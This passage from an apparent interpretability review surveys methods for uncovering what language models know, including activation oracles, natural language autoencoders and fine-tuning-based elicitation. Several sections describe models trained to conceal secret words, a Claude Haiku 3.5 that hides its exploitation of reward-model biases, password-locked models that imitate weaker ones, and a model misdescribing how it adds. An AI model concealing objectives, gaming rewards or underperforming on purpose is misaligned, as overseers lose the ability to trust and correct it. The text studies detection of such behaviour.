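They also suggested an experiment based on Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion conditions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied a concept, such as France in a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected how well Claude named France when asked to, but Claude wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. As in people, naming something and avoiding it seem to depend partly on different processes.

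The lens finds what a model is ready to put into words, so it is likely to miss a regularity that the model uses but can't state. If the lens showed no words about people while a model predicted their behaviour, the model could still have information about people, just as the absence of numbers did not mean that Claude had lost track of the line length.

### Adding by one method and describing another

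Claude can report line length when asked, but it may not be able to report how it adds two numbers. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with a substitute made of more interpretable features, then follows how these features affect each other and the answer. They checked the result by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

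They found that the model adds along parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another uses the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these are enough to determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95.

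When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the traced routes corresponds to carrying a 1. The model presumably learned this explanation from texts in which people explain addition, while training on sums produced a different method.

This is one of the clearest examples of a gap between what a model does and what it says it does, because the researchers had evidence of the mechanism and asked about that mechanism. But the question was ambiguous, since people who ask how to add 36 and 59 usually want the school method. In a more sensitive test, the model would choose which of several descriptions, including the correct one, fits what it had just done. The tracing may also have missed a route, because the substitute model only approximates the original.

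The model can also reach the answer by carrying if it writes out its working and follows the steps. It therefore has declarative knowledge of carrying, but its procedural competence rests on a different method. The mistake is to offer carrying as an account of that competence.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the invented explanations that people often give for their own behaviour. They suggest that the J-space is limited in the same way, though they say the evidence is still thin. An example from Gurnee and colleagues is consistent with this suggestion. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. The intermediate results were therefore in a form that the model could probably report, but the process that produced 21 may not have been.

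### One rule or many heuristics?

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for a general mechanism for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and several other models, but found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Individual MLP neurons responded when the numbers in a problem fitted a simple pattern, and each neuron then raised the probability of a set of answers.

When a model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron might make every answer from 150 to 180 more likely, and another every answer that ends in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and a few more neurons of this kind could single out 158. No single neuron does the subtraction. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for a particular heuristic, the model got worse mainly at the problems that heuristic covers.

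If this is right, it is more accurate to say that the model tacitly knows many smaller rules, such as one about numbers that end in 6 and 9, which together produce answers that fit the rule of addition. It is misleading to say that the model knows the rule of addition itself in the sense of Davies's causal systematicity, which requires one component behind every sum. The model also differs from a look-up table, because damage to a heuristic affects a whole family of sums and leaves the others mostly intact, while damage to a table would remove single sums.

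It would then be unfair to mark the model wrong for not stating a single rule, because a true answer would be a long list of partial rules. The school method correctly predicts the model's answers except when the model makes mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but doesn't make this mistake with 32 + 57, where there is nothing to carry. A model that misjudges the rough size of a sum could be wrong by ten in both cases. Researchers could therefore compare the two accounts by collecting the model's errors on sums that need no carrying.

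The many small rules may also share an underlying representation. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same or similar models and found that they represent a number *n* partly by its position on several circles, at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*, where *T* is 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. On the circle with *T* = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 lie. A neuron that responds to one part of this circle would look like a separate heuristic for one last digit, although all such neurons would depend on the same representation.

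Researchers could help decide between these accounts by rotating the representation of one number by 36° on this circle before the model adds it. If the model uses a shared mechanism, the last digit of every sum should rise by one, with 9 becoming 0. If it relies on separate heuristics that don't use the circle, only some sums should change.

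## Tools that translate a model's internal states into words

A probe finds only what its labels define, and tracing a circuit takes an expert a long time. Some researchers instead train a second language model (the translator) to describe the activations of the model under study (the target) in ordinary sentences. If this works, an auditor could find out what knowledge the target uses even when the target can't state it.

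The translator usually starts as a copy of the target model. It is hard to train because nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so there are no correct translations to learn from.

### Answering questions about activations

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues worked around this problem by creating situations in which they knew some of the right answers. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during the conversation. They then trained a translator to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, a task they called LatentQA.

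Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more varied training tasks. In one, the translator answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In another, it receives the activations for a few tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them, so any text can supply examples. The resulting translator, an activation oracle, takes a question along with a placeholder token for each activation. The researchers add the target's activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h* in an early layer:

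*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, so *v* is rescaled to the same length before it is added.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned a version of the game Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another task, models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

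A method that needs no access to activations did better on one of the three kinds of secret tested. It has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt, because they were not trained to.

### Describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt

With an oracle, the auditor has to think of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this requirement. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic's summary of the method, *Natural Language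 Autoencoders*, defines a good description as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it to summarise the text that led up to the activation. They then reward it for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and train the reconstructor at the same time. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

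FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average and 1 for a perfect one. If always producing the average gives a mean squared error of 1, a reconstructor with an error of 0.3 has an FVE of 0.7. The first stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

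Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and had then learned to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent that could talk to the model and use an autoencoder sometimes worked out why the model behaved oddly, even without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools.

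The output depended on the layer. Text from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but text from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. A translator may therefore fail to reveal something because it was applied to the wrong layer, which can also make a probe fail.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also used the Taboo game in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of four open models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", producing twelve models. They then used verbalisers trained only on the original models to describe the activation at every token. The secret word appeared in 14–27% of the descriptions. For Gemma 3 12B, it appeared in about 14 descriptions in an average conversation. These percentages aren't comparable with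 the oracle's 21%, which is how often its answer to a single question was right.

Reusing a verbaliser in this way seems reasonable when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders lose little of their fraction of variance explained (FVE) on lightly fine-tuned copies of the original model.

### Training the target to report on itself

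Kutsyk and Zieliński train the target model to describe its own behaviour instead of using a separate translator. They think a general question gets a stock answer because it doesn't activate what the model learned in fine-tuning. Their method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), keeps a pattern associated with the behaviour active while the model answers.

They first run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and the same number of neutral prompts. At each of eight layers, they record the activation just before the reply begins. The average difference between the two sets is the behaviour direction, *v*. They then train an adapter on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, with replies that begin along the lines of "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". If *h* is the activation during the reply, part of the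 training penalty is

max(0, 0.2 − cos(*h*, *v*))

averaged over the layers. The cosine measures how closely *h* points along *v*, so the penalty disappears once it reaches 0.2.

With this penalty alone, a model that had learned to switch into French might answer in French instead of saying that it switches into French. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore collected 168 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair described a style in plain English, and the other adopted it. A further penalty keeps the activations on the descriptive side of the difference between the two kinds of reply.

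SAR detected the planted behaviour in all seven versions of Qwen3-14B that had one. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new models. Its success rate on the seven versions ranged from 0% to 100%, and where it failed completely, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. SAR described wrong behaviours about half as often.

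Replacing *v* with a random direction produced no report, so the reports depend on the direction. But *v* may reflect the topic of the fine-tuning prompts, such as recipes, as well as what the model learned to do with them. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could read instead. It is most useful when the data don't make the result obvious, and Kutsyk and Zieliński say that some reports correctly predicted broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the data. Because the model gets extra training to produce reports, even an accurate report doesn't show that it could have stated the same thing before that training.

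### Does the translation come from the activations?

Activations contain much of the text that the target model has just read. A translator can recover that text and answer from it, in which case an auditor learns nothing that she couldn't learn by reading the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this problem, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate.

The translator may also add its own knowledge. Suppose the target reads "United States" and the translator, asked for the country's currency, answers "dollar". The target may have represented the dollar, or the translator may have recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency itself.

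*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard test couldn't distinguish these possibilities. A Llama 3.1 8B translator trained on LatentQA averaged 64% accuracy on six kinds of fact, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text instead of the activations. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate on most of the tasks.

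They also taught a target facts about invented people and gave it prompts that didn't state those facts. The translator got 72% of the people's countries right when the facts matched what the people's names suggested, but only 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. With invented names and invented attributes, it got nothing right. When they taught the invented facts only to the translator, its accuracy was 12–45%, depending on the attribute. The target didn't know these facts, so the correct answers must have come from the translator's own knowledge.

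Karvonen and colleagues had more success with shuffled facts. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Better guessing may explain part of the gap between trained and untrained oracles, since a trained oracle can at least name a plausible food when asked for someone's favourite, while an untrained copy may not give a sensible answer. A stricter baseline would give the trained oracle activations from a copy of the target model that had never learned the facts.

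The best answer to the text-inversion objection comes from giving different models the same text. Torrielli and colleagues compared positions where the three models built from the same original had read identical text that contained no secret word. The verbaliser named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of these positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbaliser were the same, so the difference must have come from the activations. This result doesn't show that the rest of each description was accurate.

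Reconstruction tests also help check whether the verbaliser and reconstructor have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

But a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the FVE measures how closely the vectors match, not whether the description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often made false claims about the text, and that further training didn't make these rarer. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

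The reconstructor also starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers. If a description quotes the target's input, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the target did, and so recompute the effects of knowledge that the description never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying of the input, though their descriptions were too short to reproduce long texts in full.

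Editing a description of a model's activation can provide evidence that the model uses the information described. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at one token of the formula and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference to Claude's activation at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The descriptions could have been based on the formula's text in the prompt, but the effect of the edit suggests that Claude was using this information.

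### Withheld words and knowledge without words

The target could say nearly all the secrets planted in these tests. A model that hints at "moon" has to represent the moon to choose its hints, and it could write the word before fine-tuning taught it not to. The Haiku model learned about reward-model biases from documents that described them. The models with invented biographies correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about those biographies.

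These results show that a translator can sometimes recover information that a model was trained to withhold or deny, but they are weak evidence that it can describe a regularity the model has never been able to put into words. A withheld word probably has a representation nearly ready for output, like those the Jacobian lens finds. But the arithmetic heuristics are spread over many neurons, and no common phrase describes them. Training may not teach a translator to describe such heuristics either, because the answers in LatentQA come from instructions already written in words, and training rewards an autoencoder for describing a heuristic only if the description helps to rebuild the activation.

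Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing knowledge that a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

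This is better evidence than the Taboo results because nobody had trained Qwen to hide these attributes. But the clues were in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 identified the attributes much more accurately from the text alone. The verbaliser may have recovered part of the text and drawn conclusions that Qwen didn't. To check, researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text and see whether those descriptions help as much. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that might help predict the next word, but did not test whether Qwen uses them to do so.

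Another of their tests does measure whether descriptions reveal the causes of behaviour. Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly when a mark appeared beside the wrong option, and a judge had to decide from a description of its activations whether the mark had caused the error. Training the autoencoder beyond the first 100 steps didn't improve these judgements, and neither did giving it activations from more layers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, descriptions of activations will often fail to reveal which rule a model follows, because a rule also covers what the model would do with other inputs.

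More training can remove useful information from the descriptions. After the first 100 steps, they became less informative about a book's period, although the reconstructions kept improving.

The chess network would be even harder to translate, because a copy of it can't write sentences and a different model would have to read its activations. Li and colleagues trained one language model, Ministral, to read the activations of another, Llama. Ministral scored no more than 20% on any of the six kinds of fact, while a Llama translator scored 41–84%.

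A suitable positive control would use several copies of a model that each follow a different planted rule but fail fair verbal tests about it. Researchers could give all the copies the same text, as Torrielli and colleagues did, and check whether the translator describes each copy's own rule. If it did, failing to find a rule in another model would be stronger evidence that the model has none.

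## Speed of fine-tuning as a measure of existing knowledge

If an auditor can't get a model to state a rule, she can try teaching it the rule and count how many examples it needs. A model that learns a task from ten examples probably had most of the required knowledge already, because ten examples can't supply much, while one that needs thousands may have started with almost none. The test doesn't depend on how well the model understands questions, so it would work even on the chess network, which could learn to label positions as coming from beginners' or masters' games.

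In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used similar reasoning to study his own memory. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and memorised them again. The second attempt usually took less time, and he called the difference savings. If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 650 to relearn, his savings were (1,000 − 650)/1,000, or 35%. He must therefore have remembered something about the lists he could no longer recite.

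Ebbinghaus knew how long each list took to learn from scratch because he had timed himself. An auditor usually doesn't know how many examples a model would need if its pretraining had taught it nothing about the task. Many of the problems with this method come from that missing baseline.

### Measuring learning in bits

Counting examples is a crude measure, because models often improve gradually and some examples are more informative than others. Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding is more precise. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same 1,000 chess positions, but only Alice knows which positions come from beginners' games. She sends Bob the labels in order. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, an efficient code needs about −log₂ *p* bits for it. A label takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 50%, but only 0.1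 bits at 93%. After each label, Alice and Bob both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and usually predict the next label better. Alice therefore sends fewer bits in total if the model learns faster.

The same idea can show how hard a probe has to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, left the network unchanged and had Alice and Bob train only a probe on its activations. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and they retrain the probe after each block. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ examples in the first block, the total cost is

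*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in block *i* + 1)

where *pᵢ* is the probability given by a probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The first block costs log₂ *K* bits per label because there is no trained probe yet.

Voita and Titov compared real parts of speech with Hewitt and Liang's random labels. In the lowest layer of ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). That layer gives a word the same activations wherever it occurs, which makes it easy to memorise a label for each word. But sending the random labels took 302 kilobits, and sending the real ones took 173. In the next layer, the probe was only slightly less accurate on the random labels (91.9%) than on the real ones (97.5%), but the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96. The probe could learn the random labels, but it needed far more data to do so.

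### Excess description length

A high total cost may mean that the model learned slowly, or just that nobody could predict the labels well. To separate the two, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the labels would cost at the fine-tuned model's final rate. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σ ℓ(*θᵢ₋₁*; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *n L*test(*θ\**)

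The sum covers all *n* training examples. *θᵢ₋₁* stands for the model's weights after the first *i* − 1 examples, and ℓ is the loss in bits on the label *yᵢ* for the input *xᵢ*, before the model trains on that example. *θ\** stands for the final weights, and *L*test is the average loss per label on new examples.

Suppose each of 1,000 two-way labels takes 1 bit to encode until the model learns the rule and 0.1 bits afterwards. A model that learns the rule after 10 examples uses 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits, which is 9 more than the 100 bits needed to encode all 1,000 labels at the final rate. A model that learns it after 500 examples uses 500 + 50 = 550 bits, an excess of 450. Both models guess at the start and are equally accurate at the end, so comparing accuracy before and after training would not reveal the difference.

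Donoway and colleagues prove that, on average over possible datasets, EDL equals *n* times the model's average loss during its first pass through the data minus its final loss. EDL therefore can't be negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new examples. Too high a learning rate, or training for too long on too little data, can break this condition.

EDL per example also can't exceed the total reduction in bits needed to encode each label. In the example above, that reduction is 0.9 bits for both models, while EDL per example is 0.009 bits for the fast learner and 0.45 for the slow one. If training approaches the best possible model as the data grow, EDL per example approaches the value given by an older measure, surplus description length. The older measure subtracts the bits needed under the best possible model, a number researchers rarely know, whereas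 they can estimate EDL from ordinary training records and a test set.

If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. This assumes the model's initial predictions are appropriately uncertain. An overconfident model could learn to spread its probability more evenly across the labels, which would give a positive EDL even though the labels follow no rule.

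### Eliciting or teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicits a capability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Elicitation can take very little data. For example, a model that can already add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with either "4" or "A simple addition problem". A single training example can settle which kind of answer it should give to thousands of other questions, without teaching it to add.

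A new capability often has several parts, and the model may need to see all of them before it can handle new cases. If a task has ten equally common parts and each example covers one at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see every part. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL per example to rise at first when fine-tuning teaches a new capability, and to fall from the start when the model already has it.

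The difference may partly depend on which dataset sizes researchers test. In the example with 1,000 labels, the fast learner's EDL per example is 0 with 5 examples, 0.9 with 10 and 0.09 with 100. The slow learner's is 0 with 100 examples, 0.9 with 500 and 0.45 with 1,000. Both curves rise and then fall. A researcher whose smallest dataset has 50 examples would only see the fast learner's curve fall, and might conclude that the two models learn in different ways when one just learns sooner.

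Donoway and colleagues also preview companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several families of models. In one, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation before measuring how it learned a related task. Fine-tuning on the related task, which had looked like teaching, then looked like elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information. This is a good positive control because the researchers knew the model already had the skill. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance.

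Researchers can also limit how much a model can store during fine-tuning. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10–100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A short program for long multiplication might fit in that space, but only a system that can already run programs could use it.

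Some of the gap may reflect only the format of the answers. A model that knows the answer but doesn't write it in the expected format will improve quickly once it learns that format. Donoway and colleagues recommend standardising the format or counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

### Capabilities that ordinary prompts miss

Fine-tuning should work quickly when a model has a capability but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked how this situation developed in small image generators. They trained the models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

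With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The researchers then took copies saved during training and either added a vector for "blue" to the activations or asked for a stronger blue than usual. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked before that, so the methods themselves probably didn't supply the capability.

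The researchers also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier copies of the same model. Those copies could then produce small blue circles from about the same point in training. The later steps therefore seem to have mainly connected the prompts to a capability the model already had. Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of faces. After two million steps, their model still didn't produce women with hats when prompted, but it did when they changed its activations.

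Researchers can also hide a capability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they fine-tuned language models to use some capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is generally enough to restore such a capability without the password. *The Elicitation Game* compares ways of bringing out capabilities hidden like this and recommends fine-tuning where possible.

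Locked models are useful positive controls because researchers can use the password to check that the capability is still there. But the lock comes from fine-tuning, which often changes a model only superficially, so the lock may be easier to undo than whatever prevents a model from stating something it learned in pretraining.

### Training on some facts to recover others

An auditor who trains a model on the facts she is testing may teach it those facts. She can avoid this by training it on some facts and testing it on others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used this held-out design to test whether unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, removes the knowledge or only hides it.

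They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. They did the same with the original model, which had not gone through unlearning, and calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy after fine-tuning)

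When unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Correct guesses somewhat inflate the recovery rate under this formula. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered (70 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 82%, of the original model's advantage over guessing. This is a little lower, but the conclusion is the same.

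Deeb and Roger also tested their design on invented people with random birthdays, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. For comparison, they trained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on some of them and tested it on the rest. It got at most 31.2% right, so there is little sign that the birthdays were still in the model after unlearning with these two methods. Unlearning may work better on such facts because fine-tuning stores them less deeply, so tests that use facts taught this way can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

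They also made a positive control by hiding birthdays inside a model. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half not to give the answers. Because the first half stayed frozen, it must still have held the birthdays. Training on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the others from 35% to 83%.

A failure to recover the facts wouldn't prove that unlearning had removed them. If each fact were hidden in a different way, uncovering some wouldn't help uncover the others. The design also works only for independent facts, so it can't easily test a skill such as programming.

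Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the performance a model had lost through unlearning.

A similar design can test whether a model can learn to state rules that it already follows. Researchers would train it to state some of the rules and test it on the others, as Sherburn and colleagues did with sorting rules and Plunkett and colleagues did with self-report training. If the model then states the other rules correctly, it can't have copied them from the new examples. It might still infer them from general knowledge, so the researchers should give the same training to a model that doesn't follow those rules.

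### Other reasons for fast or slow learning

A model may learn a task quickly because it has good general features, not because it already knows the rule. A chess network trained only on masters' games has learned how pieces attack each other and which threats are far away. It might need only a few examples to learn that beginners miss distant bishops, even if it knew nothing about beginners before.

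The best way to check is to train a matched model, which is as similar as possible but has never seen the relevant material. Suppose a network trained on both beginners' and masters' chess games learns to predict beginners' mistakes after 10 examples. If a network trained only on masters' games needs 500, the savings are (500 − 10)/500, or 98%. If it needs 12, the savings are about 17%, and most of the speed comes from general knowledge of chess. A matched language model is much harder to make, because its developers would have to remove the relevant material from an enormous amount of text and repeat the pretraining.

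A model may learn slowly because the training recipe is bad. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) fine-tuned several models on questions about cause and effect. With one learning rate, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61% to 98%, but the model lost other abilities. With a rate 20 times lower and fewer steps, its accuracy stayed at about 60%. An auditor who tried only the gentler recipe might conclude that the model lacked the required knowledge. But the higher rate made another model, Phi-3, give the same answer to every question within 50 steps. EDL also depends on every choice in the training recipe. Auditors should try several recipes before they treat slow learning as evidence of missing knowledge.

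Training meant to reveal a model's existing knowledge can also add new knowledge. Yu investigated why models do worse on questions about causes when placeholders such as "X₃" replace words such as "alarm". He trained a small adapter on 1,500 questions, with both the original words and the placeholders. The gap closed for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on new questions from the same benchmark rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with words and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders. But three of the models gained 24–44 points on both kinds of question, so training must have done more than help them use their existing knowledge on questions with placeholders.

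Results on another benchmark, CRASS, are more useful because none of its questions were in the training data. Accuracy with words rose only from 84.5% to 87.0%, while accuracy with placeholders rose from 50.5% to 62.2%. Yu concludes that the model already had the relevant information when it read placeholders but failed to use it in the same way. To support this, he trained a probe to identify the original words from the model's activations and tested it on the version with placeholders. The probe was right 48% of the time before fine-tuning and 69.5% afterwards. The 48% suggests that some of the information was already there. The increase is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught the model to infer more about the missing words.

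Even if a model learns quickly because of knowledge it already had, fine-tuning may have made it start using information that previously had no effect on its behaviour. Researchers still need an intervention to show that the original model relied on that information, just as they do after a successful probe.

### Checking what the training supplied

An easy control is to shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the inputs. In the companion experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, shuffling reduced EDL to almost zero. The original result must therefore have depended on a learnable relationship between inputs and labels. But shuffling removes that relationship whether the model already knew it or had to learn it, so this control can't separate elicitation from teaching.

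Comparing how easily a model learns true and false facts can show whether it already had some knowledge of the true ones. An auditor could train one copy of a model on the correct years of historical events, and another on the same questions with each year changed by one. Both copies have the same general features and training recipe. If nobody could guess which years are correct, and the first copy needs fewer bits to learn them, the original model probably had some knowledge of the correct years. This fits Deeb and Roger's definition of removing a fact, which requires that the weights after unlearning not depend on what the fact was. If unlearning had removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, a model should learn 1949 as easily as the correct answer, 1948.

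*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a control for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The control gives rewards at random, so they carry no information about which answers are correct. The proof compares two training runs with different answer keys but the same random draws. Both runs produce the same model, so the model can't have learned from the rewards which key was right. If it still improves, it must have got better at using its existing knowledge or the information in the questions. A mathematics problem, for example, contains everything needed to work out the answer. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned from practising.

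### What a model can already produce

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (May 2026), Li and Liu proposed a different way to distinguish elicitation from teaching, which they call creation. They ask whether the original model could already produce the behaviour with a realistic number of attempts and amount of search and training, rather than how much information training adds. They call the set of behaviours it could produce within these limits its accessible support.

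Their account borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Many training methods reward good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the ideal result of such training is

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *β* determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. With *β* = 0.2, training raises the probability of a correct answer to about 13%. With *β* = 0.1, it rises to about 96%. The model would seem to have suddenly gained a new capability, but Li and Liu would call this elicitation, because training only made an existing answer more likely.

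Some behaviours, such as writing a difficult proof, require a long series of unlikely steps. The original model almost never completes the series, so rewarding final answers gives it very little to learn from. Training can create the capability if developers combine it with search, tools or feedback on each step. Li and Liu argue that adding these matters more than the choice between demonstrations and rewards. Demonstrations can also teach a model behaviours that it would never have produced by itself.

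Their test is easy to start, because researchers can sample many answers before fine-tuning and look for correct ones. But the result depends on what counts as a behaviour. In the example with 1,000 labels, both models guess at first, so each gives the correct label half the time. If the behaviour is giving one correct label, it is accessible to both models, but if it is labelling all 1,000 examples correctly, it is practically inaccessible to both. Under either definition, the test gives the same result for the model that needs 10 examples and the one that needs 500, whereas EDL separates them.

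Sampling can also miss knowledge that a model has, such as the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first but the model never gave. If training on a few examples about other questions made the model give those answers, a test limited to 1,000 samples would count this as creation, while a held-out design would count it as recovery. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no single measure and depends on the budget. They argue for a distinction and report no experiments.

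The two approaches can still be useful together. Suppose a language model that predicts beginners' chess moves names the distant bishop in 2 out of 1,000 attempts to explain their mistakes. Training could make that explanation common without adding much information, so it would probably count as elicitation under both approaches. But a model with knowledge of chess and none of beginners might also name the bishop twice in 1,000 attempts, by guessing. The auditor would have to sample from that model too, and give it the same training, before concluding that the first model already had knowledge of the rule.

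## What models trained on human records learn about people

The chess network that predicts beginners' blunders learned from a record of what people did. The likely next move depends on who is playing, so training on such a record rewards a network for inferring who that is, whether or not its developers wanted it to learn about players.

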